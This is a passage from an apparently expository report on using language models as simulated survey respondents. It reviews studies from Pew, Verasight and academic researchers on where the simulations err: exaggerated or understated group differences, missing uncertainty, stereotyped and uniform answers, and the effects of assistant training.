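Political scientists usually want to know which people hold an opinion, and they often answer this with a regression. A regression estimates how much an answer changes with one trait while the other traits stay the same. Suppose four equally large groups rate labor unions, with these average scores (all invented):

| Group | Real people | Simulated people |
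|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats | 70 | 65 |
| Old Democrats | 60 | 75 |
| Young Republicans | 50 | 35 |
| Old Republicans | 40 | 45 |
| Everyone | 55 | 55 |

The regressions fitted to these numbers are:

> Real score = 70 − 20 × Republican − 10 × old
>
> Simulated score = 65 − 30 × Republican + 10 × old

The variables "Republican" and "old" are 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for everyone else. The simulation gets the overall average exactly right, but it exaggerates the difference between the parties by half and reverses the effect of age. The errors cancel in the average because the simulated young people are 10 points too cold and the old ones 10 points too warm.

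Bisbee and colleagues ran one regression for each of the 11 groups in each of the two years, once with human and once with simulated ratings. Of the coefficients (the numbers in front of the traits), 48 percent differed significantly between the two. Of those, 32 percent had the opposite sign, or about 15 percent of all coefficients. The simulated coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, and many were close to the human ones. Those for party had the right sign but were often too large, and those for most other traits were much less accurate. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48 percent includes some errors of little practical importance. A wrong sign is more serious, because a researcher would report the opposite of what the human data show.

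These results are consistent with the earlier ones on voting, because a model can predict votes well from party and ideology and still be wrong about how age or income relates to feelings toward Muslims. Bisbee and colleagues considered their test easy, because it used a famous American survey from years before the model's training cutoff. When they tried other questions, surveys and countries, the results were often worse.

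### The same question in April and July

Bisbee and colleagues also varied the persona. Personas with only political traits produced almost the same average error as full personas. Removing the political traits greatly increased the error for politically charged groups, such as the parties, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but made little difference for most racial and religious groups. Personas beginning "I am" produced less exaggerated polarization than those beginning "You are", but a larger overall error.

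The date mattered too. The researchers ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed from the April ones by about as much as chance would produce. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, and the July ratings followed the line:

> July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

So a rating of 0 in April became about 19 in July, and a rating of 100 became about 94. The update made the simulated public less hostile, although real people's opinions had not changed. OpenAI promised access to the old version only until September 2023, after which nobody outside the company could rerun the original study. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, but Bisbee and colleagues note that running one takes scarce hardware and more programming skill.

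### Later models

Later work has confirmed that questions close to party politics are the easiest to predict. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a person's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, both sets came from the same questionnaire. The models averaged 67 percent accuracy in predicting which party the person thought would best improve welfare, but only 23 percent in predicting where the person stood between independence and unification with China, a question with 11 possible answers.

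The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time overall. Always guessing the most common answer scored 46.6 percent, and a random forest, a conventional statistical method trained on about 960 other respondents, scored 58.3 percent. Ku and colleagues stress that the language model reached roughly 90 percent of the random forest's accuracy without training on any respondents. However, it improved on the simple guess by only about half as much as the random forest did. On the independence question, the random forest scored 56 percent, so the earlier answers contained information that the language models did not use.

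Newer models still give respectable-sounding answers more often than people do, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested two Llama models and GPT-4.1-mini on ANES questions about topics like refugees, gun regulation and help with health insurance. They labeled one answer to each of nine questions as socially desirable, such as more government spending on health insurance, and measured how much more each model leaned toward those answers than real respondents did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gap was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the gap may reflect political bias, because the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions.

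Survey interviewers often tell people that nobody will judge their answers. Adding the same assurance to the prompt increased GPT-4.1-mini's distance from the human answers by 0.065 on this scale. Asking "How would this respondent answer?" instead of "What do you think?" reliably narrowed the gap for GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama model when this was the only change. A fuller rewording of the questions had less consistent effects and tended to make the larger Llama model worse. Chapala and colleagues also found that the persona affected the answers mainly through party and ideology.

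In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer a possible explanation for both the good averages and the bad regressions. They built personas for 14,000 people in 28 European countries from background traits and 21 statements about personal values, leaving out party and ideology, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those personas. The personas predicted 19 percent of the variance in real people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's, a gap Suchecki and Florès call over-determination.

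Part of that difference arises because simulated answers vary less to begin with, so they also compute the variance due to the persona as a share of the human variance:

> Explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

R² is the share of the variance in answers that the persona predicts. Averaged over the 15 questions, it was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 for people. Most of the variance in Gemini's answers was between different personas, while most human variance is between people with similar personas. A simple check of spread would miss this difference, because Gemini's answers had 87 percent of the human variance.

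Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at temperature zero, which by itself removes random variation. They could not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini, but when they asked it the same questions three times, the variation in its answers was only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained. People's inconsistency lowers the human figure of 19 percent, but the gap remained when the researchers assumed that half of the variance in human answers was noise.

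The language models also gave the wrong weight to the traits. A statistical model fitted to real answers made predictions from the same personas that correlated at 0.44 with individuals' answers, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for about a third of the persona's predictive power for people's answers, but more than half for Gemini's and about 70 percent for GPT-5-mini's. The prompt listed the values directly before the question, which may have increased their influence. When the researchers removed the most influential trait for each question, GPT-5-mini relied most on the next most influential one in 13 of 15 cases.

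## Pew's synthetic poll and the 2026 Senate races

The tests on the American National Election Studies used old surveys, whose results a model could have learned in training. Two polling organizations have since tried silicon sampling on newer material. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on September 30, 2026, Aaron Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center simulated three of the center's recent surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. In November, Verasight reported on forecasts it had made for 14 Senate races before the results were known.

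### A twin for every panelist

Pew regularly surveys a panel of randomly selected American adults. For this test, it used only people who had also answered a detailed political survey in 2025. That left 3,398 respondents from a survey in late March 2026 and 4,981 from one in late April. The researchers drew a sample of 6,700 people from a third survey, conducted in January, because running Claude Opus 4.6 for everyone would have cost too much.

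The researchers gave each person a digital twin, a simulated respondent built from data on that individual. The twin's profile contained the usual demographic traits and details such as county, union membership, churchgoing, ideology, and whether and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. It also included the person's answers to 71 questions from the 2025 survey. Some questions were general, such as whether most people can be trusted, and others concerned specific issues, such as transgender athletes or cuts to Social Security.

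GPT-5.1 then wrote an "expert reflection" on each profile, a short list of observations from the viewpoint of a social scientist. One observation was that a young urban graduate who was online almost constantly had probably come across a wide range of networks and news sources. The reflection went into the prompt with the profile. It added guesses about the person but no new facts, so it could help the model link traits to opinions but could also introduce stereotypes.

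Claude answered each survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Each twin got the same version of the questionnaire as its human counterpart, in the same language and with the same random order of questions and options. The March and April simulations started the day after the real surveys ended. The researchers used the January survey to choose between setups, which should have helped the model on that survey.

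The average error of 12 points is based on the size of each error, regardless of whether the simulated share was too high or too low. In the congestion charge example, where the errors were 7, 14 and 7 points, the average would be 9.3. Smith and colleagues found errors of more than 15 points on 28 percent of the questions. The simulation did especially badly for Republicans and Black adults. The samples included several thousand people, so chance explains very little of these errors.

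### Approval ratings and current events

In Pew's real surveys, 37 percent of American adults approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026, and 34 percent did in April. The simulation put his approval at 46 percent both times. His real approval had last been that high in February 2025, just after he returned to office. The twins of Democrats were close to the real figures. Among the twins of Republicans, 88 percent approved in both months, compared with 72 percent of real Republicans in January and 69 percent in April.

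Using the previous survey's result as the prediction would have been much more accurate than the simulation. Approval was 40 percent in the fall of 2025, and this method would have missed by 3 points in both January and April, while the simulation missed by 9 points in January and 12 in April.

The errors on other current issues did not all go in the same direction. These are the percentages among Democrats and Republicans, including people who lean toward either party:

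| Opinion | Real D | Real R | Gap | Simulated D | Simulated R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump (April) | 5 | 69 | 64 | 8 | 88 | 80 |
| Approve of the US strikes on Iran | 9 | 67 | 58 | 9 | 93 | 84 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran | 19 | 65 | 46 | 10 | 94 | 84 |
| Acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 88 | 60 | 28 | 99 | 72 | 27 |
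| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 11 | 67 | 56 | 1 | 35 | 34 |

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Almost all of the simulated Republicans approved of the strikes, while a third of real Republicans did not. But the simulated Republicans supported the administration's officers on face coverings far less than real Republicans did. Pew picked these questions to illustrate failures, so they are not typical of the whole survey.

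Events after the training cutoff cannot be the main reason for the errors. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys by the center, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

### Too few doubts and too much knowledge

The model was instructed that people realistically don't know about some topics, but when an opinion question offered "not sure" as an option, Pew's simulated respondents chose it only 4 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for real people. For a new or obscure issue, the share of people without an opinion may be a poll's most useful result, and the simulation would miss most of it.

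The surveys also included 13 questions about facts. Real people answered about half of them correctly, and simulated people about 80 percent. For example, 52 percent of real respondents and 98 percent of simulated ones correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. Simulated respondents that didn't give the right answer nearly always chose "not sure", so the simulated responses almost entirely lacked the mistaken beliefs that real people often hold.

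On many questions, nearly all of the twins gave the same answer. Pew reports that 98 percent of them thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, a view that 42 percent of real people hold. All of them said China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62 percent of real people. On 47 percent of the questions, at least one option got no simulated responses, which never happened in the real surveys.

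The same thing happened with everyday habits. Seventy-seven percent of simulated respondents had trouble falling asleep on "some days", compared with 36 percent of real people. No simulated respondents slept four hours or less, or ten hours or more. Only 1 percent had visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13 percent of real people.

The model may have assigned reasonable probabilities to the other options, but those probabilities don't show up in the results if each twin gives only its most probable answer, as in the example of the nurse from Ohio.

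### The same people, simulated with GPT-5.1

The researchers repeated the January simulation with GPT-5.1 in place of Claude Opus 4.6. The average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude. The averages are similar, but Pew found that the two models described very different publics:

| January 2026 | Real people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
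| See clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| 2024 Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of scales, such as "extremely" and "not at all", while Claude favored the middle. Among real Republicans, 74 percent had a favorable view of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The figure was 85 percent in Claude's simulation, but 63 percent of Republicans in GPT-5.1's simulation viewed him unfavorably.

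GPT-5.1 and Claude did well on few of the same questions. Pew lists Trump's approval and face coverings among the questions where GPT-5.1 came within five points, but Claude missed both by a wide margin. Neither model was consistently better on a particular topic or type of question. A polling firm could therefore choose the model with the lower average error and still not know whether to trust it on a specific topic, such as congestion charges.

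Some features of the design may have made the errors larger than necessary. The researchers ran both models at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much a model writes to itself before answering. They also simulated individuals because they wanted answers that they could break down by any trait and check against real people, although Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for the overall percentages is usually more accurate. The online survey platform Prolific compared the two methods in a study with 996 American participants. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic personas produced three times the error of asking for the totals. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it also benefits from bad results for simulation.

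Other features of the test favored the models. Most of the questions were about politics, which is usually the easiest topic to simulate, and each person's profile included 71 earlier answers, which few companies could match. But the researchers tested a system they had built themselves, not a commercial one. A firm that sells synthetic polls could reasonably argue that its method is better, though it would have to show this on new questions.

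### Verasight's earlier attempts

Verasight, which like Prolific sells surveys of real people, has tested a series of setups since 2025. The first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), had GPT-4o-mini answer three questions as 1,500 respondents. The overall figure for Trump's approval was fairly close, but the model answered that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of him approved. On a question about zoning rules, it put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't know".

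For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting history and opinion on tariffs. These changes helped on some questions and hurt on others. On newly submitted questions from December 2025, the average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. These averages exclude questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them. It never selected 31 percent of the options on those questions, including one that 40 percent of real people had chosen.

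In June 2026, Morris, Leff and Enns described a more elaborate attempt in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They took 1,000 people's records from a Census Bureau survey and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source. GPT-5.4 reasoned about each persona before assigning a probability to each possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers averaged these probabilities, weighting them to match the population.

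The average error fell to 6.6 points. It was 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 1.8 points for the party people planned to vote for in the congressional elections. Those two errors are close to what repeated polls of 1,000 real people would show. The error was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026. These figures can't be compared directly with those of the Pew simulation, because the questions differ and because an average over answer options tends to be smaller when there are more options. Morris and colleagues also took the correct answers from the same pool of interviews they used to build the personas.

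Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes for everyone. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers less accurate. The news brief included an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated respondents moved toward that estimate regardless of their own traits. Having the model reason step by step lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, so Pew's low reasoning setting may have made its poll less accurate.

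The prompt also specified how often people should answer "don't know". For example, the range was 2 to 5 percent of the time for presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent for obscure policies. This is a workable fix for the missing uncertainty, but the resulting percentages come partly from the researchers. The method does not eliminate the cost of human surveys. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel.

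### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published on November 18, 2026, tested the method on an outcome that could not have been in any training text. For each of 14 competitive states, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a table that estimates how many people have each combination of traits. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with the polling averages from the same day.

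| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favor of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the difference between the two main candidates' shares of the vote. To get the root-mean-square error, one squares the error in each state, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. It combines an error shared by all states with errors that vary from state to state:

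> RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of errors around that average)²

For the simulated voters, this gives 8.3² = 5.7² + 6.0², and for the polls, 6.4² = 3.8² + 5.1² (with some rounding). About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans, and the rest from its larger errors in individual states.

One possible reason for the lean is that both the personas and the training text reflect earlier elections, in which Republicans did better. Another experiment, which involved no simulated voters, is consistent with this explanation. In Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here's What They Said*, Claude and ChatGPT wrote thousands of television scenes in which an anchor announced the winners. Without polls in the prompt, both models mostly had Republicans winning Texas, Ohio and Kansas. Democrats led in all three in the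 preliminary results collected for Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?*. When the prompt included polls, the forecasts mostly followed them, and the Democrat won in every scene about Texas. Including polls may make a model more accurate, but the model then depends on the real surveys it was supposed to replace.

The Senate test favors the polls only modestly. The two methods differ by just one race in the number of winners they predicted correctly, and the 14 races are not independent tests because a national swing affects all of them. Verasight also used returns from November 5, when officials were still counting votes. The polls did poorly as well. Talking Points Memo compared final polling averages with preliminary results in 12 races and found that the polls underestimated the Democrats in every one, by an average of 4.75 points. *Polling Without People*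 (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) studies the same midterms using simulated voters and offers a possible check from outside the survey industry.

### Group differences that were too large or too small

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the report by Smith and colleagues, concludes that the simulation tended to exaggerate differences between groups. In the Senate races, however, Verasight found that the simulation understated differences between groups compared with a large CNN survey of voters, though it usually got their direction right, with a correlation of 0.79. It was least accurate for young people, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents who lean toward neither party, the group that GPT-3 had also predicted least accurately.

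Part of the contradiction may come from how the researchers read the models' answers. Suppose a model gives every Republican a 70 percent chance of approving of Trump and every Democrat a 15 percent chance. If each simulated person gives the most probable answer, all Republicans and no Democrats approve, a gap of 100 points. Averaging the probabilities, as Verasight did, gives a gap of 55 points. The real gap in April was 64 points, so the first method would overstate it and the second would understate it.

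This explanation does not fit every result. The simulated Republicans and Democrats in the Pew test each gave single answers, yet their answers on face coverings were too similar. Verasight also recorded single answers in its December 2025 test, and the model made rare answers too common and common ones too rare. That result describes the whole sample, not the gaps between groups, but it shows that single answers are not always too extreme. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because GPT-5.1 portrayed Republicans as even more partisan than Claude did, and Verasight also used GPT models.

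The way the personas were built may also matter. Each of Pew's twins had a real person's combination of party, ideology and past votes. In their June test, Morris and colleagues predicted each of these separately from demographic and geographic traits, which could produce many Republicans who had voted for the Democrat in 2024. Such mixed profiles would pull both parties toward the middle, and the simulated parties were too close together. The researchers did not see this problem among Black voters, young people or college graduates, whose traits came from real Census records. But the personas in the Senate test were built differently and the differences were still too small, so mixed profiles can explain at most the June result.

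To settle this disagreement, researchers would need to give one model the same personas and questions and record both its single answers and its probabilities. Until then, a firm cannot correct its simulated results by shrinking or stretching every difference between groups.

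## Stereotyped and uniform answers for social groups

Questions with fixed options measure how many members of a group hold an opinion, but not how they would express it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had people and language models answer in their own words. For some groups, the simulated answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. For nearly all groups, the simulated answers varied too little. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and followed earlier work on models' default opinions and on caricature.

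### Default opinions and caricature

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 Pew survey questions, asked without a persona, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of politically moderate people with lower incomes. Models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and one of them gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling a model which group to answer for brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries and found that, by default, the answers were most like those of people in the United States and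 some European and South American countries.

The liberal lean is less consistent when models answer as personas. Wang and colleagues found little of it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but more in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small open model whose developer had removed moralizing answers from the training data.

Simulated answers are caricatures when they exaggerate what people think is typical of a group. *CoMPosT* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides caricature into two components. Individuation is how easily a classifier can tell a persona's answers from those the model gives on the same topic for an unspecified person. Exaggeration is how far the answers shift from language about the topic toward language typical of the persona. If the simulated nurse from Ohio discusses what a congestion charge would cost her on trips to the city, her answers may be distinctive without being exaggerated.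 If she talks about church and small-town life whatever the question, her answers score high on both.

Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political or marginalized groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Their method requires no human answers, so it can be used for groups that surveys rarely reach, but it cannot show what real members of a group would say.

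### Insiders, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues collected human answers for this comparison from 3,200 participants. They covered 16 identities: three racial groups, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three groups defined by disability (impaired vision, attention deficit disorder, and none). For each identity, some participants belonged to the group and others answered as outsiders imitating it. The team also instructed four models from mid-2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna) to speak from the perspective of each identity, such as a Black woman living in America. For each identity, they gathered 100 answers from group members, 100 from outsiders, and 100 from each model.

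One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others were about political topics on which the groups had differed strongly in earlier surveys. In a third set of tasks, participants judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote text to be more positive.

After removing words that named the identity, the researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every model answer, they found the closest answer from a member of the group and the closest from an outsider, then tested which was nearer on average. They also used five other measures, such as overlap in wording. Across the four models, this made 24 comparisons per identity for the first question and 48 for the two political questions.

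On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On politics, the count was 32 of 48 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, though real people with impaired vision have opinions on immigration that aren't based on their eyesight.

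These counts are less decisive than they look. The six measures overlap, so the 27 results out of 48 are far from independent. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so it matters little which the model's answers were closer to. The human answers differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, who were not among the groups that the models portrayed worst. There was no such effect on the toxicity and rewriting tasks, probably because the persona hardly changed the answers.

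### Uniform groups and fixed identities

The evidence for flattening is stronger. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people by nearly all of the four measures of diversity. Out of five possible categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Part of this gap may exist because people sorted their own answers while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, but measures based on the text showed the same pattern. For example, simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant described himself as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

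In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found an extreme form of this uniformity when they tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They could not analyze six of the studies because the model gave the same answer almost every time, even to questions about politics and morality.

Wang and colleagues' third concern is essentialism, the idea that a social group has a fixed nature that determines how its members think and speak. GPT-4 began replies as a Black woman with phrases like "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and replies as a White man with "Hey buddy". *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists essentialism as an error.

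Some researchers use demographic personas only to get a wide range of ideas, such as ways a new app might cause harm. Wang and colleagues tested whether this requires naming a race, gender or disability. They tried personality types, political leanings, star signs and short random biographies instead, and on every model one of these produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic labels did. The biographies usually did best, although irrelevant details that the model copied into its answers raised their score on one measure. The test shows that demographic labels are unnecessary for brainstorming, but it does not measure whether models treat identities as fixed. The evidence for that claim is the researchers' examples and their argument about what such prompts assume.

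Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to replace "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, and it failed for Black men on Llama 2. It helped less for White people, and it can't be used for people with impaired vision or non-binary people because names rarely reveal those identities.

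The other remedy was a higher temperature. GPT-4 matched people on the share of unusual words only at a temperature of 1.4, where it wrote nonsense, and it still fell short on the other three measures. Chapala and colleagues also found that more random draws barely improved the match with survey answers. A higher temperature gives the model no information about which members of a group disagree, or why.

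### Musical tastes and Singapore

Two studies from 2026 found similar problems outside American politics. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 people from a 2012 American survey about the arts. On average, the real respondents liked 24 percent of 17 kinds of music, while the simulated ones liked 40 to 46 percent, depending on the model.

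The simulations also misrepresented how tastes vary with race and gender. The table shows how much the share who like a genre differs by race or gender, in percentage points, among people who are alike in the other recorded traits. The simulated figures combine the survey's estimate with the average error across the three models.

| Genre | Comparison | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
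| Hip-hop | White minus other | −11 | −43 |
| Bluegrass | White minus other | +12 | +50 |
| Pop | White minus other | +8 | −17 |
| Gospel | White minus other | −13 | −6 |
| Broadway musicals | Women minus men | +11 | +56 |
| Country | Women minus men | +5 | +1 |

The simulation clearly caricatured tastes in hip-hop, bluegrass and Broadway, turning modest real differences into huge ones. But it reversed the difference for pop and halved it for gospel. The simulated people also followed an old class hierarchy in which the rich like classical music, although in the survey income had almost no relationship with liking it.

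Comparing only averages would have missed some of this. The typical association between two genres was about as strong in the simulation (about 0.25) as among real people (0.26), but across the 136 pairs of genres, the simulated associations were almost unrelated to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.06.

In Singapore, Lam and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions from the World Values Survey on immigration and morality. The average answers were moderately inaccurate, off by about 0.4 human standard deviations. The spread was much less accurate, with standard deviations averaging only about a quarter of the human ones. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For example, all of them said that benefits fraud is never justifiable, while real people averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

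The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had a standard deviation about 70 percent as large as that of the human answers. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model has learned that this is the moral question on which Singaporeans openly disagree. If so, a model may reproduce disagreement only where people have written about it.

Lam and colleagues did not run the same test on Americans, so their results can't show whether models simulate Singaporeans worse than Americans. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, Gemini's answers for Europeans kept most of the human variance, but both the model and the questions were different. To isolate the effect of the country, researchers would have to give one model the same questions, with equally detailed personas, in several countries. Differences within Singapore are easier to interpret. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan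 and colleagues, in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

### Who wrote the training text

Wang and colleagues attribute the models' resemblance to outsiders to their training text. Most writing on the internet does not state its author's race or disability, and text that does mention an identity may well come from an outsider. A model given the phrase "a person with impaired vision" therefore draws on what others have written about such people. This would explain why names worked better for Black personas, since bylines and usernames connect a name to its owner's writing. It also fits the groups with the worst results, since white people rarely mention their own race and non-binary people are often the subject of other people's debates. But the researchers offered this explanation for the worst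 results after seeing them, and none of these studies tested it by changing the training text.

A related explanation is that groups less well represented in text are harder to simulate. The Singaporean results for Malays fit this explanation, but most of Ma and colleagues' results do not. Their simulations matched the musical tastes of wealthier, more educated and White respondents slightly worse than those of other respondents, although they matched White respondents better on popular genres. Only women fitted the prediction overall. More text would not make the simulation more accurate if it consisted of claims about taste, such as that opera is for the elite. Ma and colleagues suggest that the internet contains many such claims and few records of what people actually listen to.

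### Rewarding the likeliest answer

For flattening, Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards models for producing the likeliest text. This is doubtful for base models. The usual objective, called cross-entropy, penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to what the writer actually wrote:

> Expected loss = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the true share of cases in which text k follows, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 70 percent of a group writes "yes" and 30 percent writes "no". A model that predicts 70 and 30 percent has an expected loss of 0.61. One that predicts 99 percent "yes" has a loss of 1.39, because it gives "no" a probability of only 1 percent. The objective therefore favors matching the split. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025)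 describes base models as reflecting the statistics of their training text well.

Those statistics can still differ from a group's opinions, because the people who write about a topic are not a random sample of the group. Always taking the most probable answer also makes answers uniform, and later training can reward one kind of answer much more directly.

### What assistant training changes

Of the possible causes, assistant training has the best evidence, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it. In the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, interview replies from assistant-trained models were far more alike than those from base models. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the concepts models express.

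Lyman and colleagues, including four of the six researchers who wrote *Out of One, Many*, compared the base and assistant-trained versions of six open models. In one test, the models had to give the opinion of someone described as liking, disliking or feeling neutral about a group. With identical prompts, about 40 percent of the assistant-trained models' replies moralized, and two thirds contained remarks made as an AI assistant. Both figures were about 1 percent or less for base models. Even when told to avoid such comments, the assistant-trained models stuck to the stated attitude only about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for base models. A third of the prompts called for dislike, but only 9 percent of the assistant-trained models' replies said anything negative. Simulations like this can't be used to study prejudice because they leave most of it out.

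The assistant-trained models did better than the base models on some measures in the second test, which repeated the word-list study from *Out of One, Many* with both versions answering for 1,322 real survey respondents. Assistant training helped the models follow the instructions and brought their use of group labels closer to the human level. But it turned lists that were too negative into lists that were too positive, and it made the words less extreme than people's. People described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and assistant training shrank that difference. Lyman and colleagues recommend testing both versions on the task at hand.

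Some of the lost variety may be harmless in other uses. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that assistant-trained models give less varied answers, but each answer contains more of the relevant information. Someone who wants advice may be better served by one answer covering several viewpoints than by several one-sided ones. In a simulated survey, however, every respondent then gives the same balanced summary.

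Assistant training also can't be the whole explanation. Wizard Vicuna had been trained to follow instructions but not to moralize, and its answers still varied less than people's. Wang and colleagues did not test any base models, so they could not separate the effect of instruction training from that of the original training text.

### Surveys of people miss groups too

Defenders of simulation can reply that human surveys are also flawed. Some groups rarely answer surveys, others are too small to appear in a normal sample, and interviewers may get polite answers instead of honest ones. Lyman and colleagues mention that simulation could help with such recruitment problems. Wang and colleagues' participants were adults who had signed up for an online research platform, and they may not represent everyone who shares their identity. But the groups that surveys miss may also be missing from the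 training text. Wang and colleagues point to the 37 percent of the world's population that had never used the internet.

On a rough comparison, simulating a group's answers would be more accurate than surveying the group only when fewer than ten members respond. If a group is evenly split on a yes/no question, a random sample of ten members misses the true share by 12 points on average. That is about the average error of Pew's synthetic poll, which had larger errors for Black adults and Republicans. The comparison assumes that the ten people are a random sample, but people who agree to take surveys may differ from those who don't.

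To test the reply properly, researchers would need a benchmark more accurate than both methods, such as a costly survey in which interviewers visit a random sample of a neglected group at home and persuade most of them to answer. They could then give an ordinary survey and a simulation the same budget and compare the results of each with the benchmark, both on the group's average opinion and on how much its members disagree. They could also test a third method that combines a few real answers with many simulated ones. Because simulated answers for these groups vary so little, the test should also count the minority opinions that each method misses.

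One objection would remain even if a simulation won this test. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish invalid results from epistemic injustice, which occurs when models systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. Wang and colleagues worry about this injustice when they compare simulated disability to studies that blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people.

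## Simulators trained on human answers

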